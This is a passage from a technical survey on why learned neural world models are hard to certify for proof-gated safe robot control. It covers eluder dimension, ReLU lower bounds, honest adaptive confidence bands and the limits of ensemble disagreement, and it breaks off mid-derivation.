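where each xᵢ lists a recorded state and action. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, this set contains the true dynamics throughout learning if β is about

8σ²·ln(K/δ).

Here σ is the size of the noise, and K is the number of functions needed to represent the whole class to within a tiny error. The reasoning is the same as for the finite list, with K representatives in place of K candidates. If the weights have a known limit and realizability holds, the set is also valid for neural networks, but it is too wide.

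Part of the width comes from β, which depends on ln K. The usual estimate of ln K is the number of weights times a logarithm. V-JEPA 2's robot predictor has 300 million weights, against at most 6.7 million frames of robot video (62 hours at 30 frames per second). Even with the logarithm set to 1, β allows networks whose squared distance from f̂ averages about 360σ² over those frames. These networks differ from f̂ by about 19 times the noise, even on inputs in the data. Counting weights is crude, and a finer count or more data would reduce this part of the width.

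The rest of the set's width is harder to remove. One extra unit can output zero at every recorded input and a positive value at an untested one, like a narrow bump in a kernel function. If the class allows the extra unit, the set contains the network both with and without it. Whether more data can ever rule out such additions depends on how many untested inputs can each have their own unit.

### The eluder dimension

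Russo and Van Roy introduced a measure of this, the eluder dimension, and Osband and Van Roy extended it to dynamics. Fix a class of functions and a tolerance ε. A new input x is ε-independent of earlier inputs x₁, …, xₙ if the class contains two functions f and g with

√(Σ ‖f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)‖²) ≤ ε but ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ > ε.

That is, f and g nearly agree on every input tested so far but disagree at x. The eluder dimension at tolerance ε is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every input is ε′-independent of the ones before it.

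Suppose full braking removes exactly b + c·w of the cart's speed, where w is the load. With exact measurements, tests at two different loads determine b and c, and therefore the speed lost at every other load, so the eluder dimension is 2. When measurements are compared only to within a tolerance, the eluder dimension of a linear class is roughly the number of unknown weights times a logarithm. For a finite set of inputs, the eluder dimension is at most the number of inputs. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) uses a variant that fixes one of the two functions as the truth. Under that variant, a finite list of K functions has an eluder dimension of at most K − 1. For kernel models, the eluder dimension is equivalent to the information gain.

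The eluder dimension matters because it limits how often the confidence set can be wide at the inputs the agent visits. Osband and Van Roy prove that the number of steps at which the width exceeds ε is at most

(4β/ε² + τ) × (eluder dimension at ε),

where τ is the number of steps in an episode. If the eluder dimension is small, the set becomes narrow along whatever path the agent takes, after a limited number of surprises.

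A large eluder dimension can overstate how many tests are needed, because it is defined by the worst order of testing. Suppose a brake fails above some unknown load, and there are ten possible loads. An engineer who tests them from lightest to heaviest may need all ten tests, since the brake could first fail at any of them, so the eluder dimension is 10. Testing the middle load first, and halving the remaining range each time, finds the limit in about four tests. If instead one of ten unrelated patches of floor may be slippery, the engineer may need to check all ten, whatever the order. Li and colleagues distinguish the two cases with a second measure, the star number, which is 2 for the loads and 10 for the patches.

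### One unit in twenty dimensions

Neural networks contain the slippery-patch problem in its worst form. Their most common unit is the ReLU, which outputs ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Dong, Yang and Ma (2022), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate their lower bounds with a single unit,

f(a) = ReLU(⟨θ, a⟩ − 0.9),

where the action a and the unknown weights θ are both lists of d numbers with length 1. The product ⟨θ, a⟩ is then the cosine of the angle between them. The output is zero unless a points within 25.8 degrees of θ, and it reaches its maximum of 0.1 when a equals θ.

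In three dimensions, that non-zero region is a cap covering 5 per cent of the sphere. As the number of dimensions grows, two random directions are more likely to be almost perpendicular, so the cap's share of the surface becomes tiny. In d dimensions, that share is ½·I₀.₁₉((d − 1)/2, ½), where I is the regularized incomplete beta function.

| Number of inputs d | Share of actions with non-zero output |
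|---|---|
| 3 | 5 in 100 |
| 10 | 8 in 100,000 |
| 20 | 1.4 in 100 million |
| 45 (as many as the race car's model) | 9 in 10^18 |

In 20 dimensions, one can choose more than 71 million directions that are all at least 25.8 degrees apart, because each choice rules out at most 1.4 parts in 100 million of the sphere. Suppose the true output is zero everywhere and the agent tests these directions one by one. Before each test, a unit pointing in the direction about to be tested fits every earlier result, because it outputs zero in all the directions already tested, but it predicts 0.1 for the new one. The eluder dimension is therefore at least 71 million for any ε below 0.1. The same argument works for any order of the tests.

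Li and colleagues use the same argument to prove a general lower bound of (R/4ε)^(d/2), where R limits the size of the weights. Dong and colleagues state a stronger bound, of order ε^−(d−1). Their proof spaces the directions ε apart, but a unit that peaks at ε has non-zero output up to a distance of √(2ε), so the proof seems to support only about half that exponent. The same correction seems to apply to their theorem that finding the best action takes on the order of ε^−(d−2) samples. Both bounds still grow exponentially with d after the correction.

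The number of tests needed to find the best action can also be calculated directly for the unit above. Suppose θ is chosen at random in 20 dimensions. Until a test lands in the cap, every result is zero, which gives the agent no reason to prefer one next test over another. Each zero rules out at most 1.4 in 100 million of the possible θ. An agent therefore needs about 36 million tests to have an even chance of finding any reward, whatever its algorithm or computing power. The example has no measurement noise, so better sensors would not help.

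The difficulty comes from the ReLU's flat region. Osband and Van Roy's bounds also cover a linear function passed through a curve g, as long as the slope of g never falls to zero. If r is the ratio of the steepest slope to the shallowest, their bound on the eluder dimension grows with r². A ReLU has zero slope for negative inputs, so r is infinite. A leaky ReLU has a small slope there, which avoids the problem for a single unit, but two leaky units with suitable weights add up to an exact ReLU. Dong and colleagues therefore note that their lower bound on the eluder dimension extends to two-layer leaky networks. Squaring the ReLU to smooth its corner does not help either, because ReLU(z)² also has zero slope for negative z.

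### From one reward to a world model

Dong and colleagues state these lower bounds for bandit problems, in which an agent takes one action, receives one reward and starts again. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) describes a bandit as reinforcement learning with a horizon of one step. The single unit becomes a dynamics rule if the state is one number and the next state is s′ = ReLU(⟨θ, a⟩ − 0.9). A method that could learn every neural dynamics rule from a modest number of trials could learn this one, so the lower bound applies to neural dynamics in general.

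The bound may still be pessimistic for a particular robot, because the states it observes usually contain more information than a single reward would. A gripper that passes near a cup without touching it exerts no force on the cup, but its camera still sees it. Dong and colleagues identify this extra supervision as a major reason why learning a model saves samples. The lower bound holds for the class as a whole because the class also contains dynamics whose observed states don't provide this extra information. Flat regions are common in robotics, since a contact force is zero until two bodies touch and then grows as they press together, much like a ReLU.

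The size of the class causes trouble even when the true rule is simple. Dong and colleagues consider the reward

⟨θ₁, a⟩/64 + α·max(⟨θ₂, a⟩ − 31/32, 0),

which a two-layer network can represent. In truth α is 0, so the reward is linear and its best value is 1/64. As long as the data allow α = 1 with some untested θ₂, an optimistic agent counts on an extra 1/32 at θ₂, twice the best real reward. It goes there, finds nothing extra, and moves on to the next possible θ₂. In 20 dimensions, each such test rules out about 3 in 10 trillion of the possibilities, so ruling out all of them takes more than 3 trillion tests. Dong and colleagues prove that the number grows exponentially with d.

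A proof-gated agent uses the same set pessimistically. If the bonus is replaced with a hazard, then for nearly every untested action the set includes a network that predicts a hazard there, and no amount of linear-looking data from other actions can rule that network out. The gated agent would therefore refuse nearly everything, for the same reason that the optimistic agent tries everything.

*Conservative Dual Policy Optimization for Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2022) explains why existing guarantees fail for ReLU networks. These guarantees usually bound the regret, which is the total reward lost compared with always acting optimally, by roughly √(D·T) after T rounds, where D is the eluder dimension at tolerance 1/T. For ReLU networks, even Li and colleagues' exponent makes D at least of order T^(d/2). When d is above 2, the bound therefore grows faster than T, so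 it places no useful limit on the regret, which can never exceed T times the largest possible loss per round. Zhang's own algorithm averages over plausible models instead of following a single extreme one, and its expected regret is at most three times the bound for an earlier method. But the proof that it reaches the optimum still requires a model class of bounded complexity, so it doesn't cover ReLU networks.

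### Whether another algorithm could do better

A large eluder dimension is a problem only for proofs that rely on it. The brake with an unknown load limit shows how loose such proofs can be, and Li and colleagues cite other work that found them too loose. They also show that a highly nonlinear class can have a small eluder dimension. Their example is the parity functions, each of which multiplies the signs of some subset of d inputs. This class has an eluder dimension of at most d, but expressing it as a linear model passed through an increasing curve takes at least 2^(d/2) − 1 features.

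To find out whether any algorithm can succeed, Foster and colleagues introduced the decision-estimation coefficient. Let g be the learner's current guess at the model, p the probabilities with which it picks its next action, and f the model that nature chooses from the class to make things as hard as possible. The coefficient is

min over p, max over f, of E[ r_f(a_f) − r_f(a) − γ·H²(f(a), g(a)) ],

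where the average is over actions a drawn from p. The first two terms are the regret of a, since r_f(a) is its expected reward under f and a_f is the best action under f. H² is the squared Hellinger distance, a number from 0 to 2 that measures how different the outcomes of a would look under f and under g. The weight γ sets how much regret a given amount of information can offset. If the coefficient is small, the learner can always choose actions that either earn close to the best reward or help it to correct its guess.

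With A unrelated actions, the coefficient is proportional to A/γ, so it shrinks as γ grows. For ten such actions and γ at one million, it is on the order of 0.00001. For the single unit in 20 dimensions, let the guess g be zero everywhere. No matter how the learner spreads its choices, some θ has a cap that it hits with probability at most 1.4 in 100 million. Under that θ, the learner loses almost the full 0.1 and learns almost nothing, so the coefficient is still above 0.07 with γ at one million.

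Foster and colleagues prove that this coefficient sets a lower bound on the regret of every algorithm. They also give an algorithm, Estimation-to-Decisions, that comes close to this bound when the class is easy enough to estimate. The later monograph *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* therefore treats the coefficient both as a limit on how low regret can go and as a guide to how much an algorithm should explore.

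 The monograph (2023) contrasts this with ordinary statistical learning, where to a first approximation there is only one algorithm to analyse.

For ReLU bandits, Foster and colleagues derive a lower bound of order 2^d from the coefficient and list it as tight. The large eluder dimension therefore correctly indicated that the problem is hard, and a better algorithm will not remove the exponential dependence on d. The coefficient is less reliable for predicting exact numbers of samples. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) narrows the gap between the upper and lower bounds, but the remaining gap reflects how hard the class is to estimate.

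### How far the worst case reaches

These results apply to the hardest functions in the class, and small changes to the function can make the problem far easier. *Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2023) studies rewards of the form f(⟨θ, a⟩), where f is known and the noise has standard deviation 1. For f(x) = x³ in d dimensions, the best algorithm needs about d³ samples to find a reasonably good action, ignoring constants and logarithms. In 20 dimensions, a random action typically has a cosine of about ±0.22 with θ, which gives a reward of about ±0.011. Detecting that reward through the noise takes about 8,000 repetitions, which is d³, and the agent can then improve its action step by step.

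The same theory explains why learning the ReLU takes exponentially many samples. Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound adds up 1/f(x)² as the cosine x rises from its starting value to ½. If f is zero over that whole range, the sum is infinite unless the agent starts beyond it, and finding such a start by luck takes exponentially many tries. They also show that the choice of algorithm matters when the curve is not flat. For the cubic, optimistic algorithms and algorithms that see only the output of a regression procedure need about d⁴ samples in the worst case, or 160,000 in 20 dimensions.

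An engineer may reasonably assume that the real dynamics contain no isolated caps of this kind. Like the bound B for kernel models, this assumption comes from outside the data, so a proof that relies on it has to state it explicitly.

Researchers can also make the problem easier by changing what counts as success. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) works on bounding the decision-estimation coefficient for any set of regression functions, which would include neural networks, by comparing the learner with a smoothed benchmark. This benchmark is the best average over a spread of actions instead of the single best action. If the spread had to cover 1 per cent of the sphere in the 20-dimensional example, at most 1.4 millionths of its weight could fall in the cap, so missing the cap would hardly affect how the learner compares with the benchmark. The benchmark is sensible for a recommendation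 system with many nearly equal choices, but it is a poor standard for a safety proof because a planner may pick exactly the action that has almost no weight in the average.

Dong and colleagues weaken the goal differently, seeking a local maximum instead of the best action. A local maximum here is an action that no small change would noticeably improve. In each round, their algorithm, ViOlin, takes the action with the highest predicted reward. It then tries slightly shifted actions to measure the slope and curvature of the real reward along random directions, and trains the model to match them. If the last action was not near a local maximum, a model with accurate slopes predicts a better action nearby, so the next choice improves. For a slope tolerance ε, the number of rounds needed is of order R·ε⁻⁸, up to logarithms, where R measures how hard it is to predict with the model class when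 an adversary picks the inputs. For two-layer networks with bounded weights, the regret measured against local maxima depends on d only through logarithms.

This is an exponential improvement in d, although ε⁻⁸ is 100 million at ε = 0.1. The proof also requires realizability, smooth rewards and an environment without randomness. Noise would be much larger than the small differences ViOlin uses to compute slopes. Dong and colleagues prove that with Gaussian noise, some problems with only d candidate functions require on the order of d samples. Their extension to reinforcement learning assumes deterministic dynamics and a policy that randomizes its actions.

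For safety, the weakness of guaranteeing only a local maximum matters more than these assumptions. In a smoothed version of the 20-dimensional example, nearly every action is a local maximum because the reward around it is flat. ViOlin can therefore stop at its first action, with a reward of zero, and still satisfy its theorem. It also never builds a set of possible dynamics, so a checker cannot use it to rule out a hazard at an untried action.

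### Finding the best action and certifying a plan

A proof-gated agent needs a proof about the one plan it is considering, which need not be the best one. The lower bounds above measure how hard it is to find good actions, not how hard it is to obtain that proof. The same is true of Foster and colleagues' coefficient, because they define it through regret.

Suppose the single unit now outputs damage instead of reward, and the agent wants to prove that a particular action a does none. One noise-free trial of a would be enough in any number of dimensions, but the gate blocks a until the proof exists, so the evidence must come from other actions. A test that finds no damage rules out every θ within 25.8 degrees of the tested action, while damage at a requires a θ within 25.8 degrees of a. Tests of actions more than 51.7 degrees from a are therefore irrelevant. In 20 dimensions, only about one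 random action in 740 is closer than that, and even a close one usually rules out only some of the θ that would make a damaging. A large dataset collected for another purpose may therefore contain almost no evidence about a.

Deliberate tests do much better. Between any two actions, the output of this unit changes by at most the distance between them. An agent that knows one safe action, 90 degrees from a, can move towards a in steps of 0.01, checking for damage each time. It reaches a after about 160 tests, and no step risks more than 0.01 of damage. The number of tests does not depend on the number of dimensions. So certifying one plan to within a small tolerance can take a few hundred tests in a class where finding the best action takes tens of millions.

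This method works only if the agent can approach the action gradually, as a robot does when it lowers its gripper a millimetre at a time. A car merging into traffic can't do this. The method also needs a trusted upper limit on the slope, which was 1 in this example because θ has length 1. In a network of ten layers, each of which can double the difference between two inputs, the limit rises to 1,024. The steps must then be 1,024 times smaller, and the approach takes about 160,000 tests.

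## Why an accurate model cannot certify its own accuracy

The slope limit of 1,024 is a worst case, and the true dynamics may be much gentler. But the data generally can't justify a lower limit and a narrower confidence band, even if a trained network predicts a million recorded transitions well and every response in them looks gentle. Statisticians found this problem in regression, the task of recovering an unknown function f from noisy measurements of its values. When f is simpler than assumed, predictions can become more accurate even if nobody knows this in advance, but confidence bands generally can't be made narrower and remain valid.

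A method is adaptive if it does about as well as it could have if it had known in advance how smooth f is. A confidence band gives an interval for f(x) at every input x. It is honest if it keeps its stated coverage for every f in the class that its user declares possible. Robins and van der Vaart (2006), in *Adaptive Nonparametric Confidence Sets*, write that dropping full honesty appears to "contradict the very definition of a confidence set". A safety proof also needs honesty, because nobody knows which function in the class describes the real world.

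### Two floors with the same data

Suppose engineers measure the grip of a warehouse floor every 10 centimetres along an aisle, on a scale where dry concrete scores 1.0. The measurements scatter around 1.0, with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1. These data are equally likely whether the floor is dry everywhere or has a narrow wet strip between two neighbouring test points, with grip falling to 0.5 in the middle of the strip.

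An honest 95 per cent interval for the grip at the middle of that strip must contain 0.5 at least 95 per cent of the time on the wet floor. The data have the same distribution on both floors, so the interval contains 0.5 just as often on the dry floor, where it must also contain 1.0 at least 95 per cent of the time. It therefore contains both values at least 90 per cent of the time, and its average length on the dry floor is at least 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Repeating the measurements at the same points would not lower this bound.

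Predictions don't have this problem because they don't have to come with an error bound. Predicting 1.0 everywhere is almost exactly right on the dry floor and wrong by 0.5 on the wet floor. Predicting 0.75 would be wrong by 0.25 on either floor, which is the smallest error anyone could guarantee. The error from predicting 1.0 is therefore never more than twice the best guaranteed error. Robins and van der Vaart credit the statistician Birgé with observing that such estimators are close to the truth, but that nobody can tell how close.

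Declaring a slope limit makes the hidden strip shallower. If the grip can change by at most 1 per metre, a dip that fits between two test points is only 0.05 deep. Noise can hide a deeper one, though. Cai and Low (2004), in *An Adaptation Theory for Nonparametric Confidence Intervals*, give a sharp bound for two candidate functions that differ by h at the point of interest:

average length ≥ h·(1 − α − Φ(D − z)).

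Here 1 − α is the coverage, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is 1.645 for α = 0.05. D is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two functions at the test points, divided by the noise. A dip 0.13 deep lowers the grip at the two nearest test points by 0.08 each, so D is 1.13 and the interval's average length must be at least 0.08. In the first example, where the wet strip needed a slope of 10 per metre, the bound was 0.45. Both bounds are for the same dry floor and the same data, and they differ only because of what the engineers declared possible.

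Knowing the shape of f can remove the dip altogether. Cai and Low mention earlier constructions of adaptive bands for functions of restricted shape. For example, if a heavier load can only weaken the cart's brake, tests at two loads bound the response at every load between them.

### What the theorems rule out

Low proved a general result of this kind in *On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals* (1997). He studied how to estimate a probability density at a single point, assuming nothing about its smoothness except a bound on its kth derivative. According to the restatement in Genovese and Wasserman's *Adaptive Confidence Bands*, for large n, an honest interval has an average length of at least a constant times n^(−k/(2k+1)), even if the true density is far smoother than assumed. A statistician can achieve the same rate by fixing the interval's width before seeing any data and using the data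 only to choose its centre.

Genovese and Wasserman extend this to regression and to bands that cover many inputs at once. For functions of one input with Lipschitz constant L, their lower bound on the width grows roughly as L^(1/3). An engineer who sets L a thousand times too high to be safe therefore gets a band about ten times as wide, and no amount of smooth-looking data will remove the extra width. They observe that people hold such assumptions loosely and can hardly check them, and conclude that "the confidence band widths are essentially arbitrary".

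Their remedy is to let the band cover a simpler function in place of f. If f is close to a simple model on average but far from it at some point, covering the simple model counts as a success, which allows the band to adapt. Their procedure fits a simple model, tests the fit, and moves to a more complex model only if the test fails, which they note is already common practice. This seems a reasonable trade-off for describing the main trend in a dataset. It would not support a proof about one particular action, because the simple model leaves out isolated spikes, and the action may be on one. On the warehouse floor, the band could miss the wet strip and still meet its guarantee.

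*On Adaptive Inference and Confidence Bands* (Hoffmann and Nickl, 2011) identifies the functions that prevent honest confidence bands from adapting to the smoothness of f. It compares a smooth class with a rougher class that contains it. With a million samples, one input and constants ignored, the best achievable error is about 0.024 for functions with one bounded derivative and 0.011 for functions with two. Some estimators achieve both rates without knowing which class f belongs to. But by Low's theorem, a band that is honest over the rougher class cannot shrink at the faster rate when f is smooth.

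An honest, adaptive band exists if and only if the declared class excludes the rough functions within a distance ρ of a smooth one. The distance between two functions is their largest difference at any input, and ρ is of the same order as the error for the rough class, 0.024 in this case. The exclusion is necessary because an adaptive band could be used as a test for bumps. A narrow band would rule out every function with a sizeable bump, but no test can reliably detect bumps much smaller than ρ. *Adaptive confidence bands in the nonparametric fixed design regression model* (Massé and Meiniel, 2018) extends the proof to measurements at evenly spaced inputs, using a row of equal bumps that don't overlap.

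Hoffmann and Nickl also show that a weaker guarantee can mislead. Since ρ shrinks as data accumulate, every fixed function eventually leaves the excluded zone. There is therefore an adaptive band that eventually reaches its stated coverage for each f in the rough class. They call it "dishonest" because the sample size at which coverage becomes reliable depends on the unknown f, so an agent cannot determine whether it has enough data to rely on the band.

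Bull (2011), in *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions*, offers the most serious way around this problem. He calls a function deceptive if it looks smooth at the scales the data can resolve but is rough at finer ones. Self-similarity excludes such functions by requiring a function to be about as irregular at large scales as at small ones, so the roughness visible in the data indicates how rough the function is at finer scales. Under this condition, Bull constructs honest adaptive bands without needing a bound on the function's norm. He also proves that such bands are impossible under even a slightly weaker version of the condition.

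A proof could use Bull's band at a particular action if it listed self-similarity as a premise. This premise has two parameters that set how similar the scales must be, and Bull suggests choosing them from knowledge of the field or by convention, as with the 95 per cent confidence level. He shows that, under a natural random model, a function has probability zero of violating the condition for every choice of parameters. But functions drawn from that model are irregular everywhere and at every scale. A safety proof also has to cover cases that are not typical of the model, such as a floor that is uniform except for one narrow wet strip.

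### A million samples in 23 dimensions

With one input, this is a minor safety problem because the band that doesn't adapt is only about 0.024 wide, and the agent can leave that much margin. The problem gets worse as the number of inputs grows.

Suppose f has a known Lipschitz constant of 1 on a unit cube and can be sampled without noise, and distance is the largest change in any single input. Across the whole cube, f can vary by at most 1. In three dimensions, a million samples on an even grid put 100 along each axis, 0.01 apart. If neighbouring samples have equal values, the value of f midway between them can lie anywhere in an interval 0.01 wide, which is good enough for most purposes.

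The half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner used as a standard test, has 17 state variables and 6 action variables. In 23 dimensions, a grid of a million samples has only about 1.8 points along each axis, so the gaps are about 0.55. No other arrangement can shrink them, because boxes around a million points can fill the cube only if their sides are at least that long. The band is therefore more than half as wide as the range of f.

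| Number of inputs | Gap with a million samples | Samples needed for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 10^6 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 10^20 |
| 23 (half-cheetah) | 0.55 | 10^46 |
| 45 (the race car's model) | 0.74 | 10^90 |

If f were known to be smoother, far fewer samples would be enough. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) gives the usual rate: with d inputs and smoothness β, roughly the number of bounded derivatives, intervals can shrink as n^(−β/(2β+d)) when β is known, but not when it is unknown. For a million samples and 23 inputs, this is about 0.58 for β = 1 and 0.04 for β = 10, ignoring constants. So a network might predict a very smooth system to within a few hundredths of its range, but engineers who can justify only β = 1 could not certify an error below about half the range. The functions that Hoffmann and Nickl would exclude also become more dangerous,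 because by the same rate their bumps can now be about half as high as the full range of f. Excluding them means assuming that no serious hazard is hidden between the samples.

Real data do not spread evenly over a cube. A running cheetah repeats much the same movements, and if its states and actions stayed on a five-dimensional surface, the gap would fall to about 0.06 for actions on that surface. A proof about a new action would first have to show that the action keeps the cheetah on the surface.

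### Guarantees on the average distance

Honest sets can adapt to some extent if they limit the average error rather than the largest error. Robins and van der Vaart build such sets as L2 balls, which contain every function whose root-mean-square distance from a central estimate is at most some radius. They split the data, fit the estimate on one half and use the other half to measure how far it is from the truth. The estimate can come from any method, including a neural network.

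The radius shrinks as the truth gets smoother, but only up to a point. Suppose the declared class has smoothness 1, with one input and a million samples. Ignoring constants, the radius is 0.01 if the truth has smoothness 1, 0.0056 if it has smoothness 1.5, and 0.004 if it has smoothness 2 or more. An estimator could recover an extremely smooth truth to within about 0.001, but the radius would still be 0.004.

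The construction also needs information that robots rarely have. When the inputs are random, Robins and van der Vaart assume that the distribution of the inputs is known, which they describe as essential. They also report a result by Baraud for a related problem, in which the declared class includes every possible list of values at the measured inputs. In that problem, if the size of the noise is known only to within a range, even a very narrow one, honest sets cannot shrink at all, because a little extra roughness looks the same as a little extra noise.

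Even if a ball with a radius of 0.004 were available in 23 dimensions, for inputs spread evenly over the cube, it would still contain functions that differ from the estimate by 1 on 16 in every million inputs. Those inputs could fill a smaller cube that spans 62 per cent of the range in every dimension. The ball therefore supports a claim about average error under the data distribution, but not a proof about a particular action, because that action may lie in the smaller cube.

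### Without any smoothness assumption

Genovese and Wasserman show how wide a confidence band must be when it relies on data alone, with no assumption that f is smooth. If engineers measure a million inputs once each, a 95 per cent band that is valid for every possible f has an average width of at least 2.2 times the noise at those inputs, even when f is flat. The simplest valid band, which puts a wide enough margin around each measurement, has a width of about 11 times the noise. At unmeasured inputs, the band is infinitely wide, because only assumptions about f can provide information there.

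Lee and Barber ask for a weaker guarantee. They want an interval for the conditional mean, the average outcome Y given an input X, when Y lies between 0 and 1. The interval must contain this mean with probability 1 − α for a new input from the same distribution as the data. This coverage is only marginal, but it must hold for every possible distribution. For a robot, X could be a camera image together with an action, and Y could be 1 if the robot drops the cup and 0 if it doesn't. The conditional mean is then the probability of a drop.

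Their answer depends on the effective number of distinct inputs, M, which is the smallest number of inputs that together account for most of the probability. The average length of the interval is at least a constant times

min(M^(1/4)/√n, 1),

where the constant depends on how random the outcomes are. The length can therefore shrink towards zero only if M is much smaller than n². Lee and Barber also construct an interval that achieves this rate when M is small enough and the initial prediction is good.

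The square of the sample size enters because of repeated inputs. Suppose the robot drops the cup in half of its trials and no image occurs twice. Every image might carry a 50 per cent chance of a drop, or half the images might lead to a certain drop and the other half to certain success, in a pattern too jumbled to recognize. The data fit both explanations equally well. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) illustrates this with a single set of data points that could come from a smooth curve with noise or from a jagged curve with almost none. Only a repeated input can distinguish the two explanations, by showing whether the outcome changes when the input stays the same.

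With a million samples and 100 million equally likely inputs, about 5,000 pairs of samples will have the same input by chance. Lee and Barber's method uses these matches to estimate the average error of any prediction, including one from a neural network, even though about 99 per cent of new inputs have never occurred in the data. With a trillion possible inputs, the expected number of matching pairs falls to one half, which is too few for the method to use.

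For images, this threshold is far too high to reach. Suppose a camera watches a motionless scene, and sensor noise puts each of the 12,288 values in a 64 by 64 colour image at one of two neighbouring levels with equal chance. The scene then produces 2^12,288, or about 10^3,699, equally likely images. The threshold is the square root of that number, so the robot would need more than 10^1,849 samples of one unchanging view. Knowing the exact distribution of the images would not help, because Lee and Barber's lower bound holds even when the input distribution is known.

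Angelopoulos and colleagues give a bound for inputs that never repeat. If every input leaves the outcome with a variance of at least σ², the average length of a 95 per cent interval is at least 1.9σ², however large the dataset. For a robot that drops the cup half the time whatever the image, this is 0.475. For one that drops it 10 per cent of the time, it is 0.17, which is far too wide for a proof that the chance of a drop is below 1 per cent. The bound loses its force when the world is nearly deterministic, because σ² is then close to zero and short intervals may be possible. They would still have only marginal coverage, which does not protect a planner's choices. (Prediction sets that must be valid at each separate input run into a similar impossibility, which limits the conformal methods discussed below.)

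Engineers can avoid the threshold by grouping images into bins. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this gives valid intervals for the average outcome in a bin without any smoothness assumption, provided that the bins are fixed in advance. A thousand trials in a bin determine its average drop rate to within 0.043. But if one image in a hundred always leads to a drop and the rest never do, the bin's true average is 1 per cent, and a planner may choose an action at an image where a drop is certain. A proof about that action can use the interval only if it also assumes that all images in the bin lead to similar outcomes. A latent world model relies on the same assumption whenever its encoder maps different images to nearly the same features.

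### From regression to dynamics

All of these theorems concern regression, in which the output of one measurement does not become the input of the next. They carry over to dynamics because regression is a special case of it. Suppose a procedure could turn recorded transitions into a confidence set that was honest for every dynamics rule in some broad class and became narrow whenever the true rule was smooth. We could apply it to regression by treating x as a state and action together, treating y as one coordinate of the next state, and resetting the system after every step. The range of the set's predictions at each x would then be an honest band that adapts, which Low's theorem and its successors rule out.

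The argument uses only two functions, so the class need not contain every rough function. The single ReLU unit in 20 dimensions supplies a pair. One rule outputs zero everywhere, and the other outputs up to 0.1 inside a cap that covers 1.4 in 100 million of the possible actions, and zero elsewhere. A million random tests all miss the cap with probability 98.6 per cent, so the two rules nearly always produce identical data. An honest 95 per cent interval must be valid under both rules, so at the centre of the cap it must contain both 0 and 0.1 at least 88 per cent of the time, even if the true output is zero everywhere. A network trained on those tests could be exactly right about every action, and there would still be no honest way to exclude a nonzero output inside the cap. Physical knowledge might exclude one of the two rules, and the argument would then fail for that pair.

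Learning dynamics also differs from textbook regression in ways that can help the agent. Each observation gives the agent more than a single number, and the agent can choose its own tests, whereas these theorems assume inputs that are fixed in advance or random. But the gate still stops the agent from trying the unproven action, and how much nearby tests reveal about that action again depends on how fast the response can change.

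## What ensembles and the bootstrap measure, in one step and over long predictions

Engineers who train neural world models rarely try to construct an honest confidence set. They usually train several networks for the same task and use their disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. ActSafe's camera-guided robots relied on such an ensemble, as did the race car with its five networks. Disagreement is easy to compute and often useful, but it measures how much training results vary between runs, which can be far less than the networks' error in predicting the true dynamics.

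### From several networks to one interval

*Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2022) describes the standard method, the deep ensemble, which has four steps.

1. Build M networks with the same architecture and different random starting weights. Each network has two outputs for an input x: a prediction f̂ᵢ(x) and an estimate σ̂ᵢ²(x) of the variance of the noise.
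2. Train every network on all the data, each in a different random order, so that the recorded outcomes become as probable as possible under a normal distribution with that mean and variance.
3. Average the M predictions to get f̂(x).
4. Add two variances:

total variance = (1/M)·Σ(f̂ᵢ(x) − f̂(x))² + (1/M)·Σσ̂ᵢ²(x).

The first term, the disagreement, represents epistemic uncertainty, and the second represents randomness in the world. A 95 per cent interval for the next outcome extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of f̂(x). For an interval for the true response, Sluijterman and colleagues drop the second term and use a larger multiplier, 2.78 for five networks, because so few networks give only a rough estimate of the spread.

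The bootstrap, an older idea from statistics, also varies the data. For each ensemble member, the engineers draw N transitions at random with replacement from the N they recorded, and train a network on the sample. Some transitions appear several times in a sample, and about 37 per cent don't appear at all. The differences among the samples stand in for the differences among the datasets the engineers might have recorded.

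In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns its policy partly from a model's predictions, and the ensemble's spread determines how much weight those predictions get. For example, *WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026) trains several world models on bootstrap samples and generates rollouts of at most eight steps from real states. At every step it computes the standard deviation σ of the predictions across all the models and several random samples from each. The policy then learns from that step with weight 1/(σ + 1), so a step on which all predictions agree counts fully and a step with σ = 4 counts one fifth. On HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for humanoid robots, the agent solved 8 of 14 tasks, while two strong competitors solved 4 and 5. A misjudged σ slows training in this method, but in a proof about a new action the same mistake could let an unsafe plan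 pass.

### Five networks that agree and are wrong

Suppose five networks learn the strength b of the cart's brake from trials on dry concrete. The planner needs a prediction of b on the wet patch in front of the shelf, where the true value is 0.4. The networks predict 0.98, 1.01, 1.00, 1.03 and 0.98.

The five networks' estimates average 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.019, so the 95 per cent interval for the true strength runs from 0.95 to 1.05. If each network also estimates noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the interval for the next braking runs from 0.80 to 1.20. All five networks predict that a cart braking from 2 metres per second, three metres from the shelf, will stop about two metres short of it. The plan therefore passes a rule that requires safety under all five networks, but the real cart hits the shelf.

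Training worked as intended, but the five networks share an architecture and a dataset with no wet floor in it, so they extend the dry pattern to the wet patch in much the same way. The bootstrap would not have helped, because every resampled dataset would also contain only dry trials.

Agreement would be strong evidence if the errors were independent. If each network were equally likely to err high or low, regardless of the others, all five would err on the same side only once in 16 times, and the truth would lie within their range 94 per cent of the time. Sluijterman and colleagues describe what happens instead by splitting the error of member i into two parts,

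f̂ᵢ(x) − f(x) = c + eᵢ.

The part c comes from the particular dataset and is the same for every member. The part eᵢ comes from the random starting weights and data order. Averaging M members gives an error with variance

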